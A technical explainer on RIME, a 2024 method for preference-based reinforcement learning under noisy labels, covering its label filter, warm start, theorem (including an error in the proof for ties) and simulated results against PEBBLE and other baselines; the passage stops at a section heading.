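# RIME: robust preference-based reinforcement learning under noisy preference labels

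## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what wrong labels do to it

RIME is a method for training agents on control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, from comparisons of their behaviour when many of those comparisons are wrong. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Someone has to write the reward function, and people often get it wrong. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that a simulated walker could earn the maximum score under a benchmark's hand-written reward while walking on one leg. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written function with one learned from comparisons. A labeler, either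 a person or a script, picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, called segments. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these labels to score each state and action, and the agent trains on the scores.

When a reward is learned from comparisons, the preference labels are the only evidence of what the task is. To handle wrong labels, RIME drops or flips those that fit the reward model poorly, and it pretrains that model before any labels arrive.

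### The training loop

RIME and PEBBLE both follow a loop set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which three processes run in parallel. The agent acts and updates its policy to maximise the reward model's predicted reward. The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent uses its updated predictions. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 labels, agents performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks.

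A labeler gives choices and the agent needs numbers, so something has to connect the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sums the predicted reward r̂ over each segment and turns the two sums into a probability:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

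Here σ¹ ≻ σ⁰ means that segment 1 is better than segment 0, and s and a are the state and action at step t. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(y(0)\,\ln P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\,\ln P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\big)$$

The label y is (1, 0) for segment 0, (0, 1) for segment 1 and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives one segment a summed reward of 2 and the other a sum of 1. The predicted probability that the first is better is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. A correct label then has a loss of −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and a flipped one has a loss of −ln 0.27 = 1.31. For any pair, the two losses differ by exactly the difference between the sums, which is 1 here. A wrong label can therefore be detected from its loss only where the model already gives the segments different sums. Where the sums are equal,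 either label has a loss of 0.69.

A wrong label can affect the model more than a correct one, because each training step changes the gap between the two sums in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler did not choose. In the example, a correct label widens the gap with a weight of 0.27 and a wrong label narrows it with a weight of 0.73, so one wrong label outweighs two correct ones. At a gap of 5, one wrong label outweighs more than a hundred correct ones.

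Wrong labels don't necessarily prevent the network from learning the right ranking. If many people compared the same pair of segments and a tenth of them chose wrongly, the loss would be lowest at a predicted probability of 90% for the better segment, which still ranks the two correctly. But in practice a pair usually gets only one label, and if that label is wrong, only what the network has learned from other pairs can counteract it.

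RIME's filtering rules compare each label with the model's prediction using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a definite label, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy loss, because both are minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. For a tie, the KL divergence is smaller than the cross-entropy loss by ln 2, or about 0.69.

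Christiano and colleagues had already made some allowance for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that people make errors at some constant rate, however obvious the answer is. The assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which caps the loss on any one label at about 3.

### PEBBLE

PEBBLE, on which Cheng and colleagues built RIME, aims to get by with fewer labels. It starts without any. An untrained agent moves at random, so its segments look much alike and a comparison between them teaches little. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase of exploration, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

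$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

The term s_t^k is the k-th nearest neighbour of the current state among the states the agent has already visited. The reward grows with the distance to that neighbour, so the agent visits a wider range of states. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, this phase lasted 10,000 steps.

Reward learning and agent learning then alternate. At regular intervals the program selects pairs of segments, the labeler compares them, and the reward model trains on the answers. Lee and colleagues tried selecting pairs at random, pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most, and pairs with predictions nearest to 50%. Both uncertainty-based rules beat random selection on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, but not on simpler tasks. Their drawback when labels are unreliable is that they favour the pairs on which a flipped label is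 hardest to spot.

The agent learns by soft actor-critic, which trains a policy together with a Q-function, an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action, and adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from stored experience as well as fresh experience. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy learners, which need far more interaction with the environment but handle a changing reward better. Because the stored rewards came from earlier versions of the reward model, PEBBLE recomputes all of them whenever the model changes. On Quadruped, this relabeling improved performance considerably, and exploration improved it further. But when a wrong label distorts the reward model, relabeling also distorts the rewards on all the agent's past experience.

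In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched the performance of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Those labels came from a script that always answered correctly.

### Scripted labelers, and what 10% errors did

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test what happens without that assumption. Its labelers are scripts with access to the task's true reward function, so experimenters can measure how well the agent really does and can set the error rate, the share of labels that contradict that function. RIME's evaluation uses five of them, here with the settings in the official *B-Pref* code:

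- Oracle always prefers the segment with the higher summed true reward.
- Equal answers as the oracle does, but calls a tie when the two sums are close. "Close" means within 10% of what the current agent earns on average over a stretch that long.
- Skip discards the pair when both segments fall below that same 10% mark.
- Myopic discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the end of a segment dominates. In a 50-step segment the first step has under 1% of the weight of the last.
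- Mistake takes the oracle's answer and flips it with a probability of 10%.

A sixth labeler picks its answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true rewards. It often errs when the two reward sums are close (27% of the time when they differ by 1) and hardly ever when they are far apart.

The mistake labeler produces uniform noise, meaning that every label is equally likely to be wrong regardless of what the segments contain. The myopic and random labelers produce feature-dependent noise, where the chance of an error varies with the segments' content. This difference matters for any method that tries to detect errors, because feature-dependent errors can form a pattern that a network learns.

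Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE did fairly well with the oracle, equal and skip labelers and often poorly with the mistake and random ones. B-Pref shows these results as plots, so the numbers below come from Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), who reran its setup with ten runs per condition in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Each score is PEBBLE's performance as a fraction of that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training.

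| Task | Labels | Oracle | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (walking) | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped (walking) | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Button Press (robot arm) | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweep Into (robot arm) | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Standard deviations across runs were between 0.15 and 0.26, so the drops on Walker and Button Press are within the ordinary spread, but the drop on Quadruped is larger. Errors also cancelled most of the benefit of collecting more labels on Quadruped. Going from 500 to 2,000 labels raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 when all the labels were correct, but only from 0.48 to 0.55 when a tenth of them were flipped.

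Agents perform worse as the label error rate rises. When Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE on Button Press with 10,000 labels, the agent's success rate was 93% at an error rate of 10%, but fell to 22% at an error rate of 20% and 18% at 30%. On Walker with 500 labels, the return (the total true reward of an episode) fell from 749 to 490 to 230 over the same error rates.

Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing, a standard regularisation method, on Walker with the mistake labeler. It replaces a definite label such as (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05) so that the model does not train towards full certainty. They called the gains marginal.

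A 10% error rate is about right for people labeling Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), observed mistake rates of 5 to 10%. Errors at that level did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports error rates of 55% and 60% for two sets of human labels on Adroit, a suite of tasks for a simulated robot hand. Random labels would disagree with the true reward only about half the time, so these people may have been judging by something other than the reward function rather than making mistakes.

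Wrong labels can also harm a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of reward models for language models, found that swapping 10% of the training labels reduced accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The margin between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving once 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller of two models and once 33% were wrong for the larger. An agent in a control task trains on the size of the predicted rewards as well as their order, so a reward model that still ranks most pairs correctly may train the agent poorly.

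### The small-loss principle, and why it is hard to use here

Research on image classification offers a way to find wrong labels without knowing the right ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on versions of them with random labels or random inputs. Networks can fit pure noise if they train for long enough, but these learned simple patterns before they memorised. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass over the data. Many real images were classified correctly in nearly every run or wrongly in nearly every run, which suggests that the network had learned patterns that some images fit and others do not. With noise, examples differed much less in how often the network classified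 them correctly.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a plausible mechanism. Correctly labeled examples of one class share features, so their gradients (the adjustments computed from each example) point the same way and add up. Gradients from wrongly labeled examples are inconsistent and partly cancel out. So early in training, a wrongly labeled example tends to have a high loss, because the network has learned the pattern that the label violates but has not yet memorized the exception. This is the basis of the small-loss principle, which treats examples with low loss as trustworthy and the rest as suspect.

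Using the loss to tell right labels from wrong ones is harder in preference-based reinforcement learning, and Cheng and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that labels are few. The CIFAR-10 experiments had 50,000 labeled images, whereas a locomotion agent may get 500 or 1,000 comparisons in total, arriving in batches. The first batches are too small to show much of a pattern, so the loss separates right from wrong labels poorly when the agent most depends on those labels. A network with three layers of 256 units can also memorise a few hundred labels quickly, after which the wrong ones have a low loss too.

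The second reason is that the data shift during training. As an agent learns to walk, it produces segments unlike any in the earlier comparisons, whereas an image dataset stays the same throughout training. The reward model may predict badly on these new segments, so a correct label can have a high loss just because the behaviour is new. A filter that discards every high-loss label would then throw away the most useful information for training the reward model.

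Labels have to be collected throughout training, as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only from early behaviour and captured only part of the true reward. Agents that maximised this part behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A filter therefore has to check new labels against a reward model that is still learning.

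## How RIME filters labels, and what its theorem proves

RIME adds a filter and a warm start to PEBBLE. The filter, called the denoising discriminator, sorts the labels every time new ones arrive. The warm start trains the reward model before there are any labels. The rest of PEBBLE is unchanged, so the agent still learns by soft actor-critic, and the program still recomputes the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

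### The algorithm in order

In the pseudocode that Cheng and colleagues give, training runs like this:

1. The agent explores for 9,000 steps (2,000 on Cheetah, a running task) and earns PEBBLE's exploration reward. At every update of the policy and the Q-network, the reward model also trains to predict that reward.
2. When exploration ends, the policy, the Q-network and the reward model all carry on from their current state. The program sets a number called ρ to infinity. From then on, ρ tracks how well the reward model fits the labels it trains on.
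3. At regular intervals the program picks pairs of segments, the labeler compares them, and the answers join a store of all labels so far. On Walker this happens every 20,000 steps, in ten sessions of 50 or 100 labels.
4. The program compares each stored label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the labels that fit, flips those that fit extremely badly and leaves out the rest.
5. The reward model trains on the kept and the flipped labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
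6. The program recomputes the rewards on all past experience and sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it has just used.
7. The agent trains on the new rewards until the next session.

RIME can reverse any decision from step 4 because it stores the labeler's original labels. It can use a label it left out earlier once the reward model's prediction matches it, and it can restore a flipped label to its original value.

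### The two thresholds

RIME keeps a label if the KL divergence between the label and the model's prediction is below the lower threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t \, s_{\text{KL}}$$

The symbols have these meanings and settings:

- ρ is the largest loss on trusted labels at the last update.
- α is a fixed weight. The theory allows values above 0 and up to 0.5, and Cheng and colleagues use 0.5 everywhere.
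- s_KL is the standard deviation of the KL divergences, a measure of how widely the labels differ in fit.
- β_t sets how much tolerance that spread buys. It starts at 3 and falls in a straight line to 1, by 1/30 per training epoch of the reward model on locomotion tasks and by 1/300 on robot-arm tasks. It therefore reaches 1 after 60 or 600 epochs. On Walker, 60 epochs is roughly a third of the total.

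The first two terms come from the theorem below. The third allows for unfamiliar behaviour, which can give a correct label a high loss. RIME flips any label whose divergence is above the upper threshold, which is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.91.

The divergence of a definite label is its cross-entropy loss, so a threshold τ corresponds to the model giving that label a probability of e^(−τ). On Walker, the lower threshold settled at 0.972, so RIME then kept labels to which the model gave a probability above 38%, which allows mild disagreement. On Button Press, it settled at 0.711, or 49%, so RIME kept a label only if the model roughly agreed with it. The upper threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.1%.

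With Walker's final threshold, three sample labels fare as follows:

| Probability the model gives the label | Loss | What RIME does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | keeps it |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | drops it |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | flips it |

RIME flips a label only if the model's summed rewards for the two segments differ by at least 6.9. Over 50 steps, that is an average difference of 0.14 per step on a scale from −1 to 1, so small differences can add up to the threshold if they consistently favor the same segment.

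Cheng and colleagues flip these labels rather than discard them to use more data and make the model's predictions more confident. Adding a flipped label has little immediate effect, because its initial weight in training is under 0.001. Removing the original label matters far more, because it would have pushed the model's prediction the other way with a weight of nearly 1, but discarding the label would also have removed that push. As training continues, a flipped label can hold the model to its current prediction for the pair, which helps if the prediction is right but otherwise reinforces an error. Flipping a label that marks a tie changes nothing.

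When a label falls between the thresholds, the model disagrees with the labeler but isn't sure. A later method, *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), gets its labels from a vision-language model, a network that matches images to text, and sorts them with RIME's two thresholds. It then sends a random sample of the labels between the thresholds to people for relabeling, as far as the budget allows.

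### What the theorem proves

Theorem 4.1 in the RIME paper gives a minimum loss for wrong labels. Its assumption is that the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The derivation takes three steps. If the correct answer has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives it a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The wrong answer then gets at most 1 − e^(−ρ). So a label that states the wrong answer has a loss of at least

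$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.1, for example, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 90.5% and every wrong one at most 9.5%. Wrong labels then have a loss of at least 2.35, so any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates them from correct labels. With ρ = 1, correct labels can have losses as high as 1 and wrong ones as low as 0.46, so no threshold is guaranteed to separate them.

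The ranges stay apart only if ρ < −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is equivalent to e^(−ρ) > 1/2, or ρ < ln 2 (about 0.69). In that case, the model gives every correct answer a probability above 50%. The theorem therefore guarantees separation only for a reward model that already ranks every pair correctly. Such a model could still learn from the labels how large the differences in reward should be, but it would no longer need them to tell which segment is better.

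The assumption is also stronger than it looks, because the proof applies it to pairs that the labeler got wrong. The data contain no correct label for those pairs, but the model's loss on the correct label must still be at most ρ. A network that has memorised a wrong label breaks the assumption for that pair, so the theorem does not guarantee that the filter will catch memorised errors.

The assumption is at least plausible under uniform noise, since scattered errors give the network no pattern to learn. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes RIME's filter as an adaptation of the small-loss principle and states that such methods perform well under uniform noise. The assumption is less plausible under feature-dependent noise.

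The theorem doesn't depend on the number of labels, the error rate or the network. It doesn't bound how many wrong labels pass the filter or show that repeated rounds of filtering and training improve the reward model, so both need to be tested experimentally.

### Where the filter departs from the theorem

RIME uses an approximation to the bound. For small ρ, the exact expression is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2, and this is where the first two terms of the lower threshold come from, with α = 0.5. For large ρ the two expressions behave quite differently:

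| ρ | Exact bound | Working formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.70 |
| infinity | 0 | infinity |

The working formula is always higher than the exact bound, so it keeps more labels. Its lowest value is 0.31, at ρ = 2, so RIME never drops a label to which the model assigns a probability above 74%. Above ρ = 2, the formula rises again while the exact bound keeps falling towards zero.

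This departure is useful in practice. In the first session ρ is infinite, so RIME accepts every label and the reward model has data to train on. With the exact bound, the first two terms would be zero, and RIME would accept only the labels whose loss fell within the tolerance term. However, the theorem does not justify accepting every label.

A more serious gap is that RIME doesn't use ρ as the theorem defines it. In the theorem, ρ is an upper bound on the loss of every correct label. In RIME, it is the largest loss among the labels that passed the filter last time. This leaves out the correct labels with the highest losses, which RIME dropped, and includes any wrong labels it kept. If the reward model fits its training labels so closely that the largest loss is 0.05, the working formula gives a threshold of 3.02, and the next session will keep any label to which the model gives a probability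 above about 5%. This leniency is harmless if the model fits closely because it has learned the task, since wrong labels will have even higher losses. But if the model fits closely because it has memorised wrong labels, the filter will be most lenient when it is least able to detect them.

The tolerance term moves the threshold further from the theorem. Cheng and colleagues include it because unfamiliar data tend to make the loss fluctuate, so a wide spread of losses may mean that the agent's behaviour has shifted. But wrong labels also widen the spread. For example, if the model ranks every pair in a batch correctly, with a gap of 3 between the summed rewards, and 30% of the labels are wrong, then correct labels have a loss of 0.05, wrong ones have a loss of 3.05, and the standard deviation is 1.37. At the starting value of β_t, the tolerance alone is 4.1, which is enough to let every wrong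 label through. At the final value, the tolerance is 1.37, and whether the wrong labels pass depends on ρ.

RIME risks keeping some wrong labels to avoid discarding correct labels about new behaviour. The theorem gives a lower bound on the loss of wrong labels, and RIME sets its threshold above that bound, so some wrong labels may fall below the threshold and be kept. Because β_t falls during training, RIME takes most of this risk early, when the model's disagreement with a label is the least reliable sign that the label is wrong.

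### An error in the proof for ties

The proof also covers pairs whose two segments are equally good, and here it contains a mistake. For a true tie, a cross-entropy loss of at most ρ confines the model's prediction to a range around 50%, with an upper end of

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4e^{-2\rho}}}{2}$$

If the labeler wrongly names one segment as better, that label can have a loss as low as −ln p. To get the same bound as before, Cheng and colleagues need p to be no larger than 1 − e^(−ρ). They write z for e^(−ρ) and study the difference between the two quantities:

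$$f(z) = z + \frac{\sqrt{1 - 4z^2}}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad 0 < z \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

RIME correctly finds that f is zero at both ends of the interval, rises until z = √2/4 and then falls. So f is never below zero on the interval, and it peaks at about 0.21. RIME concludes instead that f is never above zero. Its inequality is therefore reversed, and the bound fails for every ρ above ln 2.

Suppose ρ is 1.386 and the model gives one of two equally good segments a probability of 0.933. The true label is a tie, and its cross-entropy loss is 1.386, so the assumption holds. A label that wrongly prefers the segment the model favors has a loss of −ln 0.933, or 0.069, which is below the theorem's claimed minimum of 0.288.

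The error has little bearing on RIME's main experiments. The mistake labeler only swaps one definite answer for the opposite one, so it never turns a tie into a preference, and Cheng and colleagues place this case outside that setting. The error also doesn't narrow the range in which the theorem is useful. The cross-entropy loss on a tie is at least ln 2 whatever the model predicts, so data with true ties can never meet the condition for a clean separation. The error would matter to anyone who relied on the bound for labelers who must choose between equally good segments.

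### The warm start

A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions is of little use early in training. A freshly initialised network predicts similar total rewards for most segments, so correct and incorrect labels have similar losses. Filtering mistakes at this stage can also compound, because training the model on badly chosen labels makes the next round of filtering worse.

RIME therefore trains the reward model during exploration, when the only reward available is the one for reaching unfamiliar states. That reward has no fixed range, whereas the reward model's output always lies between −1 and 1. To match them, RIME subtracts the mean exploration reward, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to just inside that interval:

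$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t) = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}}(s_t) - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

A state of average novelty scores 0, and one that is three standard deviations above average scores 1. The reward model then learns to predict this score by minimising the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{MSE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat r(s_t, a_t) - r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t)\big)^2$$

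The agent explores using the same normalised reward. By the time labels arrive, its Q-network estimates how much novelty will follow each action and its reward model scores the novelty of each step, so the two are consistent. RIME keeps both for preference learning, along with the policy. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues kept only the policy and the stored experience, and started preference learning with a new Q-network and reward model.

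Cheng and colleagues tested this changeover on Walker and Quadruped with 30% of the labels wrong. When they switched an agent to preference learning after 20,000 steps of exploration, its return dropped sharply. With the warm start, the drop was smaller and the agent recovered sooner. They attribute the drop to the new Q-network, which learns from a reward model distorted by wrong labels, guides the policy poorly and so erases what the agent gained from exploring.

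The same kind of forgetting occurs without any preference labels. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a policy to a medium level, paired it with a random Q-function and continued training. Performance decayed because the untrained Q-function gave a poor signal and the policy lost what it had learned. So part of the drop in PEBBLE probably comes from the reset and would occur even if every label were correct.

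To support their explanation, Cheng and colleagues prove a second result, Theorem B.2, on how errors in reward become errors in value. Let δ be a ceiling on the average absolute error of the learned reward, over the states and actions that the policy visits. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The average error in the Q-values is then at most

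$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

RIME's experiments use γ = 0.99, which makes the factor 100. An average error of 0.05 per step can then become an error of 5 in value.

That limit is a worst case, and reaching it isn't necessarily harmful. If the learned reward were too high by δ at every step of an endless task, the value error would equal the limit, but the ranking of actions wouldn't change. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't detect such an offset. The theorem shows that reward errors can add up over time, but it doesn't show that they cause the drop. Its bound is the same whether the Q-network is new or carried over.

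The Q-network may not be worth keeping after pretraining. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports that when a pretrained policy continues learning online, simple pretraining of the Q-function often gives little benefit over random initialization. The pretrained Q-function estimates the value of the pretrained policy, whereas online training converges to a different one. The mismatch should be larger in RIME, because its Q-network has learned the value of novelty rather than of the task. If keeping the Q-network helps, the more likely reason is that it agrees with the reward model when pretraining ends, so the policy doesn't have to follow a random signal while the first labels come in.

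With the warm start, segments have different predicted sums from the outset. Whether those differences help the filter depends on the task. An agent that has to walk probably does better when it reaches unfamiliar states than when it stays where it began, so novelty is a rough guide to which segment is better. In a task that rewards holding still, novelty would be misleading, and the model could predict the wrong preference with high confidence. A difference of 0.14 per step is enough to trigger a flip, and that is less than half a standard deviation of the normalised exploration reward.

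The infinite starting value of ρ limits the harm. As the pseudocode stands, a correct label to which the warm-started model assigns a very low probability in the first session meets both conditions, so the reward model trains on both the original and a flipped copy. The original has a weight of at least 0.999 and the copy at most 0.001, so training moves the model toward the labeler's answer. From the second session on, the lower threshold is finite, and a correct label can be lost if training on the first batch has not corrected the model's bias toward novelty.

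## The authors' simulations with scripted labelers

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks, mainly with the mistake labeler, which flips each correct answer with a fixed probability. In Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), the agent learns to move a body, and its score is the return, which can reach 1,000. In Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer, from the Meta-world suite, it controls a robot arm that has to press a button, sweep a ball into a hole or hammer a screw into a wall. The objects in these three tasks start in random positions, and the score is the success rate.

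They ran each method ten times at error rates of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. An agent that trained on the true reward served as a ceiling. The rivals were PEBBLE and three methods that extend it to get more out of each label:

- SURF crops segments to create extra training data, and adds labels that the reward model itself predicts with high confidence.
- RUNE pays the agent a bonus for exploring where the reward model is uncertain.
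- MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q-function performs.

The number of labels rose with the error rate:

| Task | 10% and 15% errors | 20% and 25% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

All methods had the same label budget at a given error rate, so they can be compared fairly with each other. The budget differed between error rates, which makes it unfair to compare one method's results across them. On Hammer, for example, RIME succeeded 46.5% of the time at a 10% error rate and 58.5% of the time at a 30% error rate, but it had four times as many labels at 30%.

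A script produces labels instantly, but Christiano and colleagues found that people take three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a person would need about an hour to provide 1,000 labels and between 67 and 111 hours to provide 80,000.

### Results against PEBBLE and its successors

These are the averages over all five error rates, with standard deviations for RIME and PEBBLE:

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | Best of SURF, RUNE and MRN |
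|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 838 ± 133 | 692 ± 193 | 584 |
| Cheetah | 602 ± 96 | 605 ± 127 | 539 |
| Quadruped | 416 ± 181 | 209 ± 107 | 153 |
| Button Press | 86% ± 23 | 50% ± 30 | 43% |
| Sweep Into | 52% ± 43 | 19% ± 30 | 16% |
| Hammer | 42% ± 42 | 26% ± 32 | 12% |

RIME beat PEBBLE on five tasks and tied with it on Cheetah. The spreads around the averages are large, partly because they combine differences between runs with differences between error rates. Each average covers 50 runs, so the averages are more certain than the spreads suggest. By a rough calculation, RIME's lead is about seven times its standard error on Quadruped and Button Press, over four times on Walker and Sweep Into, and only about twice on Hammer.

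On Hammer and Sweep Into, the average success rate is a poor guide to how any one agent performs. Success rates that average 42% can have a standard deviation of at most 49 points, which happens only if every agent always succeeds or always fails. The standard deviation for Hammer is 42 points, and it is just as large within a single error rate. So most of RIME's agents probably either learned the task well or hardly learned it at all.

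PEBBLE beat its three successors on every task. On Hammer, MRN had a success rate of 67% with correct labels, against PEBBLE's 37%, but with the mistake labeler it averaged 6%, against PEBBLE's 26%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to need fewer labels rely too heavily on the quality of those labels. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that SURF does poorly because its reward model generates labels, which can multiply the errors when the model has learned from wrong ones.

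### Other ways to train on noisy labels

None of those methods is designed to handle wrong labels, so beating them doesn't show that RIME's filter is good. Cheng and colleagues therefore added four techniques from research on noisy labels to PEBBLE and compared them when 30% of the labels were wrong, running each one five times.

Adaptive denoising training (ADT) discards the labels with the highest loss. The share it discards rises during training to a maximum of 30% in these simulations. Mean absolute error (MAE) replaces the cross-entropy loss with the gap between the label and the predicted probability. Under MAE, a correct and a wrong label on the same pair have equal influence on the model, whereas under cross-entropy the wrong label has more influence whenever the model already ranks the pair correctly. The t-CE loss keeps only the first four terms of a series expansion of the cross-entropy,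 which caps the loss on any label at about 2.1. Label smoothing moves each label toward 0.5, as in Lee and colleagues' earlier test.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22% ± 14 | 9% ± 5 |
| with ADT | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74% ± 21 | 38% ± 26 |
| with MAE | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71% ± 31 | 18% ± 27 |
| with t-CE | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36% ± 35 | 20% ± 31 |
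| with label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28% ± 21 | 4% ± 2 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80% ± 28 | 59% ± 42 |

RIME has the highest average on all four tasks, but its lead over ADT is small on Quadruped (301 to 295) and Button Press. On Walker the lead is 169 points, but that is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Discarding the worst-fitting labels, as ADT does, accounts for much of the improvement over PEBBLE, and ADT's rule is far simpler than RIME's. ADT did have an advantage here, because the maximum share of labels it could discard matched the true error rate. RIME doesn't need to know that rate, which would be unknown outside a simulation.

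The PEBBLE score on Quadruped is probably too low for this comparison. It equals the score that Cheng and colleagues report elsewhere for PEBBLE with 2,000 labels, whereas RIME scored 301 with 4,000. With 4,000 labels, PEBBLE scored 165, still well below RIME.

### Other scripted labelers

Cheng and colleagues also ran RIME, PEBBLE and MRN with the oracle, equal, skip and myopic labelers on four tasks, five times each. RIME's average score across the four labelers was 954 on Walker, against 869 for PEBBLE, and 727 on Quadruped, against 691. On Hammer, RIME's average success rate was 59%, against 49% for PEBBLE. All three methods had near-perfect success on Button Press.

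RIME still led on Walker, 959 to 877, when the labels came from the oracle, which makes no mistakes. The filter had no wrong labels to remove, so the lead more likely came from the warm start.

Of these four labelers, only the myopic one makes feature-dependent errors, and it was a mild test of RIME because it hurt PEBBLE on only one task. On Walker, PEBBLE's return fell from 877 with the oracle to 763 with the myopic labeler, while RIME's stayed at 952. On the other three tasks, PEBBLE did about as well with the myopic labeler as with the oracle, or better. The paper has no results for B-Pref's random labeler, which errs mostly on close pairs and which Lee and colleagues had found to be among the most harmful.

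### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of the warm start and the filter, Cheng and colleagues removed parts of RIME and retrained it five times in each condition:

| Parts in use | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button Press, 10% errors | Button Press, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Dropping and flipping | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
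| Warm start and flipping | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and dropping | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| All (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80% |

On Walker with 30% of the labels wrong, the warm start alone adds 52 points to PEBBLE's return and the filter alone adds 26, but together they add 310. This fits the reasoning behind the warm start, since 1,000 labels in ten sessions give an untrained reward model little time to become accurate enough to filter labels. With 10% wrong, the filter alone scores below PEBBLE, though by less than the spread between runs.

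Button Press depends much less on the warm start. The filter alone raises the success rate from 22% to 65%, about three quarters of the full gain. The reward model gets 20,000 labels on this task, spread over 200 sessions, so it can recover from a poor start.

The evidence for flipping labels is weaker than the evidence for dropping them. Cheng and colleagues state that flipping always brings some improvement, but adding it to the warm start on Button Press at 10% errors lowered the success rate from 93% to 90%. Flipping helped most on the same task at 30% errors, where adding it to the rest of the method raised the success rate from 51% to 80%. This gain is surprising because the flipped labels start with almost no weight in training. Some of it may be due to chance, since there were five runs and the standard deviations were nearly 30 points.

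The ablation tests the warm start only as a whole, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from the pretrained reward model or from keeping the Q-network.

### The same number of labels at every error rate

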